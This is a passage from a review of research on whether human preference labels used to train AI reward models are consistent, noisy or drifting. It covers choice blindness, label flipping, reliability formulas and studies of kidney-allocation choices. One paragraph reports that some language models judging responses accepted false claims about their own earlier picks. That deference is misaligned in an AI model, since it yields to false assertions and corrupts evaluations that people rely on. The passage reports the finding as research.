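Calling the high-ratio raters inconsistent is questionable, however. Someone who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy laws and 95 to a plan for stalking an ex-partner varies a lot within one theme, and she should. Someone who rates everything about privacy at 90 varies very little. The strict rater would then look consistent and the discerning one inconsistent, which might produce part of the link between inconsistency and leniency. (Dividing by each person's usual variation corrects for some of this, but probably not all.)

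Verdicts from small panels are also unstable. The team simulated panels of five raters. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five reaches the opposite verdict about 41% of the time, even if every rater is consistent. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 changed verdicts when only low-ratio raters vote and 11 when only high-ratio raters do, but they don't relate these counts to the 18.6%. The verdicts clearly depend on who is on the panel, but the team leaves open whether the stricter verdicts are better or would train a better reward model.

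Engineers might answer all this with better statistics, by fitting a separate β for each person and each kind of item. When β is 0, meaning that choices are random, a label doesn't change the scores, so a random verdict on a greeting does no harm. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but object that they place non-attitudes and constructed preferences on one scale of noisiness, although a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that their inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, unlike ordinary noise, which has no direction.

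These objections seem answerable, because a model can include a term for wording or for leniency. Getting the right data is harder. An engineer can estimate the effect of wording only if people see the same item in more than one wording. And unless people see some items twice, an unusual taste is easily mistaken for unreliability, because in both cases the person keeps disagreeing with everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing people 5% of their items again would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

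### Swapping people's choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their answers are switched. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. For some pairs, the next page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 trials, this was the response they had rejected.

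The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of them missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

One of Wu's participants compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned Venus. The page then showed her the other, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised its "specific and accurate information".

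The experiment doesn't establish that people like her never had a preference. Wu traced where the written reasons came from and found that more of them matched the response the person had originally picked (34.5%) than the swapped one on the screen (21%). Another 35.5% were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"), and the remaining 9% were the objections. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed more than they said at the time.

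Participants could miss a swap for ordinary reasons. The two responses were on the same topic, the participants had read both only a moment earlier, and the page no longer showed the responses side by side. They may also have trusted the website over their own memory. Participants who missed a swap may therefore still have preferred the response they originally chose.

Wu would have had to ask people to choose again to find out whether their original preferences were stable, and he lists this as future work. In earlier experiments that he cites, people's later choices between faces shifted after a swap towards the face they had been told they preferred, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed their voting intentions. These results are good evidence that accepting a swap can change a preference, but they don't show what the preference was like beforehand.

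The 91% figure is also not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary labelling the computer stores the click and nobody swaps it afterwards. The experiment does undermine the common practice of checking labels by asking people to explain them. A fluent explanation of the morning-star response was not evidence that the participant had picked it. Interviews about people's reasons have the same problem.

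Using language models as judges instead of people would not obviously solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models, in a calm tone, that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But some of the models were apparently just checking the claim against their earlier explanation. When that explanation was removed, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

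### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He took about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic, reversed a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. He then tested the models on comparisons he had not changed.

The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives a higher score to the response people picked. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin between the two scores shrank much faster, falling by half when Wu had reversed 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model, or 32.6% for the larger one.

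The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this gap. Suppose people pick the warm answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the scores. Now reverse a random 20% of the labels. The warm answer keeps 80% of its 90 verdicts out of 100 and gains 20% of the other 10, which makes 74:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A share of 74% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.05. That is half the earlier difference, but the warm answer still scores higher, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. With random reversals, this holds until the reversal rate reaches 50%, when the difference is zero.

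A smaller margin need not do any harm by itself. If every difference halved, the reward model would still put all answers in the same order. But Wu found that the order changed as well. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model reversed its ranking of the two responses in 11.3% of the test comparisons. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1% of the comparisons went from right to wrong while 5.2% went from wrong to right.

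To test how reversed labels affect a chatbot's answers, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and had reward models trained on partly reversed labels pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then graded the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet the models trained on reversed labels gave their own picks higher scores as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

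It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. Wu considers the small-margin case more worrying because people are least consistent on close calls. But this test probably exaggerates the danger, because Wu reversed every small-margin label in that 30%, while a labeller who guesses at random on close calls would reverse her usual answer only half the time.

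### Steady averages, unsteady people

Pooled judgements look much better. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an advertisement should go before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it, or at the end. People compared two versions at a time, and a variant of the Bradley-Terry model turned 1,548 comparisons into one score for each position. When the ad carried a "Sponsored" label, placing it at the end scored 0.364 and placing it before the answer scored 0.176. The team split the conversations into random halves, calculated the four scores separately for each half, and checked how well the two sets agreed. For overall preference, this split-half reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement.

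Averaged answers to different questions can also be consistent with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of the two chatbot answers in each of 90 pairs, first overall and then, in another round, separately for meaning and form. When three annotators' ratings were averaged for each pair, the meaning and form ratings both helped to explain the overall rating, meaning much more than form. The annotators judged similarity, not preference, but random ratings wouldn't have produced this pattern.

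None of this requires any individual's answers to be stable. Suppose 1,000 labellers see the presentation pair in March and again in June. None of them has a settled view, but all lean slightly towards warmth, so each has a 60% chance of picking the warm answer each time. About 600 will pick it in each month, give or take 15 or so, and a developer who compares the two totals will see a stable majority for warmth. But any one labeller picks warm both times with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and blunt both times with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Her chance of repeating her own answer is therefore 52%, barely above the 50% expected if she chose at random.

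The same thing happens with split-half figures. If r is the reliability of a single judgement, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k judgements:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single judgement has a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 300 judgements has a reliability of 30/30.9, or 0.97. In the advertising study, each position appears in nearly 400 comparisons per half, so a figure of 0.97 is possible even if single judgements are close to noise. Ai and colleagues claim only that the pooled pattern is reproducible. Even the model they trained to predict individual verdicts, with a tie as a third possibility, was right only 50.5% of the time with the label and 55.8% without it.

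One of the PluriHarms pairs shows the contrast in real data. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, one from a "security researcher" and one from somebody studying the subject, received average harm ratings of 48.2 and 49.3. Yet 22.2% of the people who rated both put them more than 30 points apart, and these differences cancelled out in the averages because some people rated the first request higher and others the second.

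For a company that trains one chatbot for everybody, a steady average across people may be enough, provided that their errors cancel out and don't come from a shared bias, such as favouring longer answers. An assistant meant to learn what one user wants can't rely on errors cancelling out between people.

There is much less evidence on whether individuals make the same judgement twice, and their consistency looks modest. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about them and the other didn't. People should be especially likely to have real preferences in a case like this. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% where they had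 first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be chance, but because of it the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

A repeat rate of 68% could arise in at least two ways. People might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 36% plus half of 64% is 68%. Or they might have a mild preference on every pair and follow it 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 is also 0.68. (Both calculations ignore the "about the same" button, which people could also press.) In the first case, a developer should find the random answers and discard them. In the second, every answer is worth keeping, but one in five goes against the person's usual preference.

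## How can a changed preference be told from a noisy answer?

The ChatGPT users who changed 32% of their verdicts within three days may have come to want something different, but people whose preferences stay the same also contradict themselves surprisingly often.

### Different answers from an unchanged preference

A labeller may always prefer the warm answer for the panicking speaker but press the wrong button 10% of the time. Her verdicts in March and June will differ if she slips in only one of the two months. The probability that she slips only in March is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and slipping only in June is equally likely, so her verdicts will differ 18% of the time even though her preference never changes.

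To separate noise from change, a researcher can ask the same question twice within one session, when preferences have had little time to change, and again later. If 12% of repeated answers differ within a session and 20% differ across two weeks, the share of preferences that changed is slightly more than the 8-point difference. This is because errors can also hide a change, as when someone who has switched from preferring the warm answer to the blunt one presses "warm" again by mistake.

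Let c be the share of preferences that have reversed. An unchanged preference produces different answers 12% of the time. A reversed one produces different answers 88% of the time, because the slips that would have made the answers differ now make them match. So

0.20 = 0.12 × (1 − c) + 0.88 × c

and c = 0.08 / 0.76, or about 10.5%.

This rate describes the whole group and is of little use for judging any one person. If the researcher repeats 100 questions, 20 answers change, but only about 9 of these changes (0.88 × 10.5) come from a changed preference. So when a labeller picks the warm answer and, two weeks later, the blunt one, the chance that her preference has changed is only 46%. If the researcher asks her twice in each session, and she picks the warm answer both times in the first and the blunt one both times in the second, the chance rises to about 93%.

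If a study doesn't repeat questions within a session, it can only loosely estimate how many preferences changed. The ChatGPT users changed 32% of their verdicts, so the share of their preferences that changed could be anywhere from zero, if noise caused every difference, to 32%, if there was no noise.

A preference that weakens without reversing is harder to detect. If the labeller's chance of picking the warm answer falls from 90% to 75%, two of her answers differ 18% of the time within the first session, 37.5% within the second, and 30% across the two. That is only 2.25 percentage points above the within-session average of 27.75%. This excess is always the square of the change in probability, here 0.15². Detecting it reliably would take thousands of repeated questions. If most labellers had moved in the same direction, a simple count of warm verdicts would show the change much sooner.

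### Memory and carelessness

The 10.5% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in the first answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the second. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer, because they tend to repeat it even if it was a mistake.

Suppose noise alone would make 18% of repeated answers differ, but a third of the labellers remember their answer from half an hour ago and repeat it. Only 12% of answers then differ within the session. Two weeks later nobody remembers, so noise alone would make 18% differ. If 20% actually differ, the share of changed preferences is 0.02 / 0.64, or about 3%. The researcher sees the same 12% and 20% as before, but the correct figure is less than a third of the earlier one.

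Waiting longer between the two questions reduces the memory problem but gives preferences time to change. Valera warns in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that retesting after a few days can make a test look more reliable than it is, while retesting after several months can make it look less reliable. No interval is certain to be long enough for people to forget their first answer and short enough for their preferences to stay the same.

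The calculation also assumes equal error rates in both sessions. If the labellers were tired in the second session and erred 15% of the time, noise alone would make 19.5% of answers differ across the two weeks, and less than 1% of preferences would have changed. A researcher could detect this by repeating questions within the second session too, because about a quarter of the repeated answers would differ.

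An increase in careless errors can look like a change in preference. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer the warm answer. If everyone errs 5% of the time, the warm answer gets 77% of the verdicts. If everyone errs 30% of the time, it gets 62%. A developer who saw 77% in March and 62% in June might wrongly conclude that labellers had come to like warmth less.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, make a similar point about the gap between choices and prices that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported. They collected 323 earlier experiments and compared the share of people who chose the safer bet with the share whose valuations favoured it. Researchers had usually treated a gap between these shares as evidence against stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out how large the gap could be if preferences were stable and only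 the noise differed between choices and valuations. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments clearly conflicted with stable preferences.

They reached a different conclusion with data that linked each person's choices to their valuations. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. The mismatch had no consistent direction, and they caution that such a rejection may only mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that group totals are a weak test of stability and that researchers should follow individuals.

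### Adding a third wave

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method that separates noise from change by asking the same people the same question on three occasions, which survey researchers call waves. The question doesn't have to be repeated within a session.

Suppose 400 chatbot users rate how much warmth they want, from 0 to 100, in March, June and September. The correlation between two months' ratings is 1 if people keep the same positions relative to one another and 0 if the earlier ratings don't help predict the later ones. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however many months separate the ratings. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between March and September more than the correlation between March and June or between June and September.

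To turn this into formulas, treat each rating as the person's preference plus an error. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from preferences. Stability, s₁₂, is the correlation between the preferences themselves in waves 1 and 2. If errors are unrelated to preferences and to one another, only preferences make the ratings in two waves vary together. But errors spread the ratings out more widely than the preferences, which multiplies the correlation by √ρ once for each wave. The observed correlation is therefore √ρ × s₁₂ × √ρ, and the same reasoning applies to the other two:

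r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The third line needs a further assumption, that March preferences are linked to September preferences only through June ones. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third removes both stabilities:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Dividing r₁₂ by ρ then gives the stability from March to June. Two possible sets of results show how much this estimate depends on the third wave.

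| | Preferences have moved | Nothing has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, March and June | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation, June and September | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation, March and September | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Reliability | 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Stability between neighbouring waves | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.00 |

A researcher who stopped in June would see a correlation of 0.60 in both cases. It could come from a good question (0.80) and shifting preferences (0.75), or from a poor question (0.60) and fixed preferences (1.00), since both pairs multiply to 0.60. Two waves give only one equation for these two unknowns, so a larger sample wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

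Valera applied the method to 74 people who took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, just after it, and again six months later. The first two scores correlated at only 0.59, which might suggest a poor test. Heise's formula gave a reliability of 0.98 and a stability of 0.60, so the test seems to have been sound and the course had changed who knew more than whom. (With so few people, the 0.98 is only a rough estimate.)

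The three correlations can't reveal a change that all users share. If every user came to want ten points more warmth, their relative positions would stay the same, and so would the correlations. To detect the change, a researcher would also have to compare the averages.

### How the three-wave method can mislead

Heise's formula assumes that reliability is the same in every wave. A later version by Wiley and Wiley assumes instead that the amount of error is constant, so reliability can vary as people's preferences spread out or converge. According to *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012), both versions give the same reliability for the middle wave, so this assumption matters less than the one about how preferences change.

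Hout and Hastings applied Heise's method to 265 General Social Survey questions that the same Americans answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010. They suspect the method failed for employment. During a recession, someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 may be more likely to be working in 2010 than someone who had no job in either year. The 2006 answer then helps to predict the 2010 answer even when the 2008 answer is known, and the formula treats some real job losses as measurement error. A labeller who stops liking warm answers during a hectic June and likes them again by September would cause the same problem.

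The formula can also give estimates above 1, the highest possible reliability. For one survey question, about confidence in the federal government, the estimate was 10.0. This can happen when the correlation between the first and third waves is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. Less extreme errors are common in small samples. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.45 has a margin of about 0.08 either way, which by itself could move the estimated reliability in the table from 0.80 to anywhere between 0.68 and 0.97. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that estimates vary most when stability is low, and that even small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly.

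A good statistical fit doesn't guarantee that a model's estimates of reliability and stability are right. *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data* (Hargens, Reskin and Allison, 1976) used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. The four-wave version of the model fitted the counts very well, and it estimated their reliability at about 0.64 and the stability of the chemists' output from one year to the next at 0.95. Neither figure was believable. The first would mean that errors in the index accounted for more than a third of the variation between chemists, and the second that the chemists published with almost perfect regularity.

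Hargens and colleagues then recounted the articles from one of those years using a separate index. They concluded that each chemist had a fairly steady propensity to publish, but that actual output varied around it from year to year. The index measured each year's output accurately, with a reliability of 0.94. The 0.64 described how well one year's count indicated the underlying propensity. A model in which both indexes made the same mistakes fitted the data equally well, but Hargens and colleagues rejected it because two unconnected organisations had compiled the indexes.

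Preferences could easily behave like the chemists' output. A user with a deadline may want short answers this week and her usual long ones next week. Even if she reports each preference accurately, Heise's method would count her deadline week as noise. This may be acceptable for a company building a long-term profile of her, but an assistant answering her this week needs to know about the deadline.

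Heise's model also doesn't fit people with a steady underlying preference over longer periods. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) points out that the model implies correlations between waves keep shrinking towards zero as the time between them grows. If people keep returning to the same baseline, the correlations level off instead.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether people make lasting changes or only fluctuate around a baseline by predicting each person's third-wave answer from their first two. If people make lasting changes, the second answer should be the better predictor because it is more recent. If they only fluctuate, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Warmth ratings of 70, 40 and 40 look like a lasting change, while ratings of 70, 40 and 70 look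 like a temporary dip.

Someone who answers 70, 70 and 40 adds almost no information to the 2020 test, because the first two answers are identical. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) therefore fitted models of lasting change and of fixed baselines to all three answers and compared their performance. The fixed-baseline models performed better in 71% of 536 sets of survey data. The method can detect that some people have made lasting changes, but it can't estimate how many. It also can't distinguish a temporary change of opinion from a mistaken answer, because neither persists.

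### When the scale or the question changes

All these methods assume that a rating of 60 means the same thing in every wave. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three ways a person's rating can change.

Suppose a labeller gives the warm answer six out of seven for helpfulness in March and four in June. She may like it less, which is an alpha change, a real change measured on a constant scale. Or she may have seen hundreds of excellent answers since March and now keep six for the very best. That is a beta change, in which she uses the scale differently but likes the answer as much as before. In a gamma change, the question's meaning has changed for her. For example, "helpful" may have meant comforting in March and informative in June, so her two ratings measure different things.

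*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* recommends ruling out gamma change first, then beta change, and treating only the remaining difference as real change. It also argues for checking individuals, whereas earlier work had looked for these changes in whole groups. If half the labellers became stricter and half more lenient, the two shifts could cancel out in the group average.

In a study of chatbot answers, a researcher could check for beta change by including the same few reference answers in every wave. If the labeller's ratings of all of them fall by two points, she has probably become stricter. Direct comparisons also help, because a stricter labeller who likes the warm answer as much as before will still pick it over the blunt one.

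Comparisons don't protect against gamma change, since a labeller who now takes "more helpful" to mean "more informative" may switch her pick. One sign would be that her helpfulness ratings used to rise with an answer's warmth and now rise with the number of facts in it. But her own preference may not have changed if her employer issued new instructions. If she instead came to see facts as the best form of help, her beliefs or her values may have changed, and the ratings alone can't show which.

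### Finding change that isn't there

Jack Brehm introduced a simple experiment in 1956, and for about fifty years psychologists thought it showed that choosing changes preferences. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Psychologists call this "spreading", and they explained it as people convincing themselves that they had chosen well.

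In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the experiment would find spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate a Monet print and a Chagall print at six out of ten. Ann's real liking is seven for the Monet and five for the Chagall, and Ben's is the reverse, so each first rating is off by a point. Ann picks the Monet and Ben picks the Chagall. If they rate the prints again without error, each gives seven to the chosen print and five to the rejected one. Both appear to have changed their minds after choosing, but their choices only reflected preferences that their first ratings had missed.

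Chen and Risen offered a mathematical proof that this happens whenever ratings and choices both partly reflect stable preferences and the ratings contain some error. They also applied the argument to a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The children first chose between two equally rated items, A and B, and then between the rejected item, B, and a third equally rated item, C. They picked B 37% of the time. Egan and colleagues had expected 50% if the first choice had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less.

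But a child who picks A over B probably already had one of three preference orders, from most to least liked: A, B, C; A, C, B; or C, A, B. C beats B in two of these three, so children with stable preferences would pick B over C about a third of the time, which is close to what they did.

To test their argument on adults, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice in one sitting. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it. If choosing causes the spreading, only the students who chose before the second ranking should show it.

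Students who chose a print between the first and second rankings moved the two prints apart by an average of 2.20 places. Those who hadn't yet chosen moved them apart by 1.75 places in the direction of their later choice, and the difference between the groups was well within chance. In both groups, 23% of students reversed the order of the two prints between rankings. Chen and Risen also ran Brehm's usual analysis on their data, leaving out students who had chosen their ninth-ranked print before ranking again but keeping everyone in the other group, and got a statistically significant effect.

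Their second experiment was less clear-cut. Each of 100 students made a single choice and was to receive the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the difference was real, choosing caused about half of the spread and the rest was an artefact.

Later work suggests that choosing does have some effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's proof is wrong in general but can be repaired for a particular case. They also noted that spreading occurs in "blind choice" experiments, in which people choose without knowing which option is which, so their choices can't reveal an existing preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the methods,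 recommends corrections including Chen and Risen's own comparison with people who choose last. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies free of the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The error in the proof doesn't make the original experiments valid, because spreading has been observed before the choice.

*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* linked the remaining change to whether people remembered their choice. People may come to like a print more because they remember choosing it, or they may rate it higher only to seem consistent with the choice they remember, in which case the rating has changed without a change in preference.

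The same artefact, known as regression to the mean, can affect research on chatbots. If a developer asks people for a second rating only when their first was unusually high, the second ratings will be lower on average even if nobody's preference has changed, because many of the high first ratings were too high by mistake.

### What a study of drift needs

To find out whether its labellers' preference for warm answers drifts between March and September, a company should show them some of the same pairs of answers in both months and in June, because two sessions can't separate drift from noise. It should also repeat some pairs within each session, to measure the noise directly and detect whether labellers become more careless. Hiding the repeats among many other pairs makes them harder to remember. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), for example, used 60 scenarios and repeated six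 of them in every session.

The repeats within a session also help with the problem that Hargens and colleagues found. If labellers' ratings correlate at 0.94 within a session but Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.64, much of the apparent noise may be real preferences that last for a day or a week. Labellers who remember their earlier answers could produce the same gap, so the company should also measure the preference in a second way, for instance by asking for a comparison as well as a rating.

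Some of the repeated questions should use different wording and show the two answers in the opposite order, to measure how much these details affect the verdicts. The company should use the same mix of wordings in every wave, because new questions in September could produce a difference that looks like drift. A few fixed reference answers would help show whether labellers are using the rating scale differently.

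Finally, the study needs a comparison group, because answering the same questions repeatedly may change what people want or how they answer. In September the company could recruit new labellers in the same way as in March. Suppose 77% of the original labellers' verdicts favoured warmth in March and 62% do in September. If the new labellers' figure is 76%, taking part in the study has probably changed the original group. If it is also 62%, the cause is more likely to lie outside the study, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike and the original one hasn't lost a particular kind of person. To find out whether using a warm chatbot causes the change, the company would have to assign people to it at random and keep them all in the analysis, whichever answers they picked.

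## How much do preferences change, and do trained models keep up?

Few AI researchers have asked the same people the same questions often enough to see whether their preferences change. In two studies, researchers repeatedly asked people which patient should get a kidney, and in another they followed everyday preferences for 13 weeks. Outside AI, researchers have followed attitudes to risk for up to twenty years, and seriously ill patients' wishes about treatment for up to six years. People's answers changed in all these studies, but only the risk studies separate changes in preference from noise.

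### Who should get the kidney?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports the first kidney study, run by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues. Hospitals have fewer kidneys than patients who need them, and some researchers want software to help allocate them in line with people's moral views. Surveys usually collect such views once, but Boerstler and colleagues collected them up to ten times in two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who had answered at least half the questions.

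In every session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Three of these were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life rather than 5, had waited longer and had two elderly dependents rather than none, while the second patient's only advantage was being able to work a few more hours a week. The other three pairs were meant to divide people.

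The researchers measured response stability by counting how often a participant chose each patient in a repeated pair and dividing the larger count by the total. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

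Misclicks explain very little of this instability. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They weren't rushing either. On one hard pair, they spent 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the rest. Their answers were least stable when their other choices suggested they saw the two patients as about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent and picked either patient, so their answers could change without any change in preference.

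Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of these completed at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and people who finished all five took a little over eight days. Each session again had 60 comparisons and six repeated pairs. Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so the 404 participants saw it six to ten times.

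The patients now differed in up to eight features. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second 10, but the second was better on everything else. The second patient had been on the waiting list for seven years, compared with one for the first, and had committed no violent crimes, compared with two. In the hardest pairs, each patient was better on four features. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

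These percentages look smaller than the 32% of verdicts that ChatGPT users changed within three days, but the two measures differ. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time gives two different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. (A group that averages 20% would have a lower figure if some of its members are much less stable than others.)

The kidney measure also makes random answers look fairly stable. A participant who tosses a coin each time she sees a pair will usually favour one patient by luck, so over six showings her response stability would average 66%, not 50%. Her instability would average 34%, which means an instability of 20% is more than halfway between perfectly stable and random answers.

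### Changed minds or noisy answers?

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise. Answers were less stable on pairs that were difficult for the participant, and among participants who seemed to weigh more features or took longer to answer. But noise would produce at least the first pattern. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a fixed preference contradicts herself more often when the two options' scores are close. Noise might also explain the second pattern, because a statistical model fitted to random answers tends to spread its weights over all eight features, which makes a careless participant seem to consider all of them.

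Each pair appeared twice per session, so Keswani and colleagues could have compared changes within a session with changes between sessions, as in the last section. Their response stability measure combines the two. They have released their data, so someone else could still make the comparison.

Their second measure, model stability, uses all 60 answers from a session. For each participant and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts her choice from the patients' features. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs and calculated how much the predictions agreed beyond chance:

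model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the predictions agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

Two models of the same participant can disagree even if she hasn't changed, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine her weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating participants who apply a fixed list of rules and never make a mistake. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of pairs on average. For real participants the figure was 79.6%, not far above the 73.4% for models of two different people. They take the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. However, occasional mistakes would also lower agreement, even if a person's weights stayed fixed.

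As in Heise's three-wave method, drift would appear as lower agreement over longer intervals. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell with time, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Fatigue could also cause this decline, because the longest intervals are between the first and last sessions.

They then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
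|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that kept shifting |

A median split puts about half the participants on the unstable side of each measure, however stable the whole sample is, so the size of the last group (153 people) is not an estimate of how many people changed their minds.

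The first two groups may have narrowed their attention to one feature because they were tired. They may also have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers would be the better guide. Keswani and colleagues leave both possibilities open. There is a hint in favour of fatigue. When participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, those in the first two groups named more features than their choices seemed to use. Someone who still thinks that waiting time matters but has stopped considering it may just be saving effort. (People's accounts of their own choices aren't very reliable, though, as the choice blindness experiment showed.)

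The shifting weights in the last group are also hard to interpret. The correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift is not strong evidence of change, because the researchers calculated the total by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next. That total can only rise, even for someone who answers at random. This group answered faster than the third one, which fits with less careful answers.

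### Do personal models fall behind?

To see how instability affects AI, Keswani and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a separate neural network on 80% of each participant's answers, then had it predict the other 20%. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. This shared model narrowed the gap to 5 percentage points but made more errors than the personal models in every group.

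An error gap of 0.16 could arise even if the personal models were up to date. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, a model that perfectly represents her current preference will still mispredict 20% of her answers.

A better test is to train a model on one session and see whether its errors increase over later ones. Errors increased for the least stable group, clearly in three of four such tests, but the increase was small. In the researchers' regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate starts at about 14% for the most stable group and 24% for the least stable. Between the 10th and the 240th later question, it rises by about 2 percentage points for the most stable group and 4 for the least stable (assuming the regression uses natural logarithms).

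Most of the gap therefore existed from the start. Over about a week, unpredictable answers seem to have reduced the models' accuracy more than drift did. Even the small rise might reflect growing carelessness in later sessions rather than a change in participants' views about kidneys.

### Everyday preferences around planned events

A week may be too short for preferences to change much. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. They also built a separate test for chatbots, but its users are simulated, so only the survey is evidence about people.

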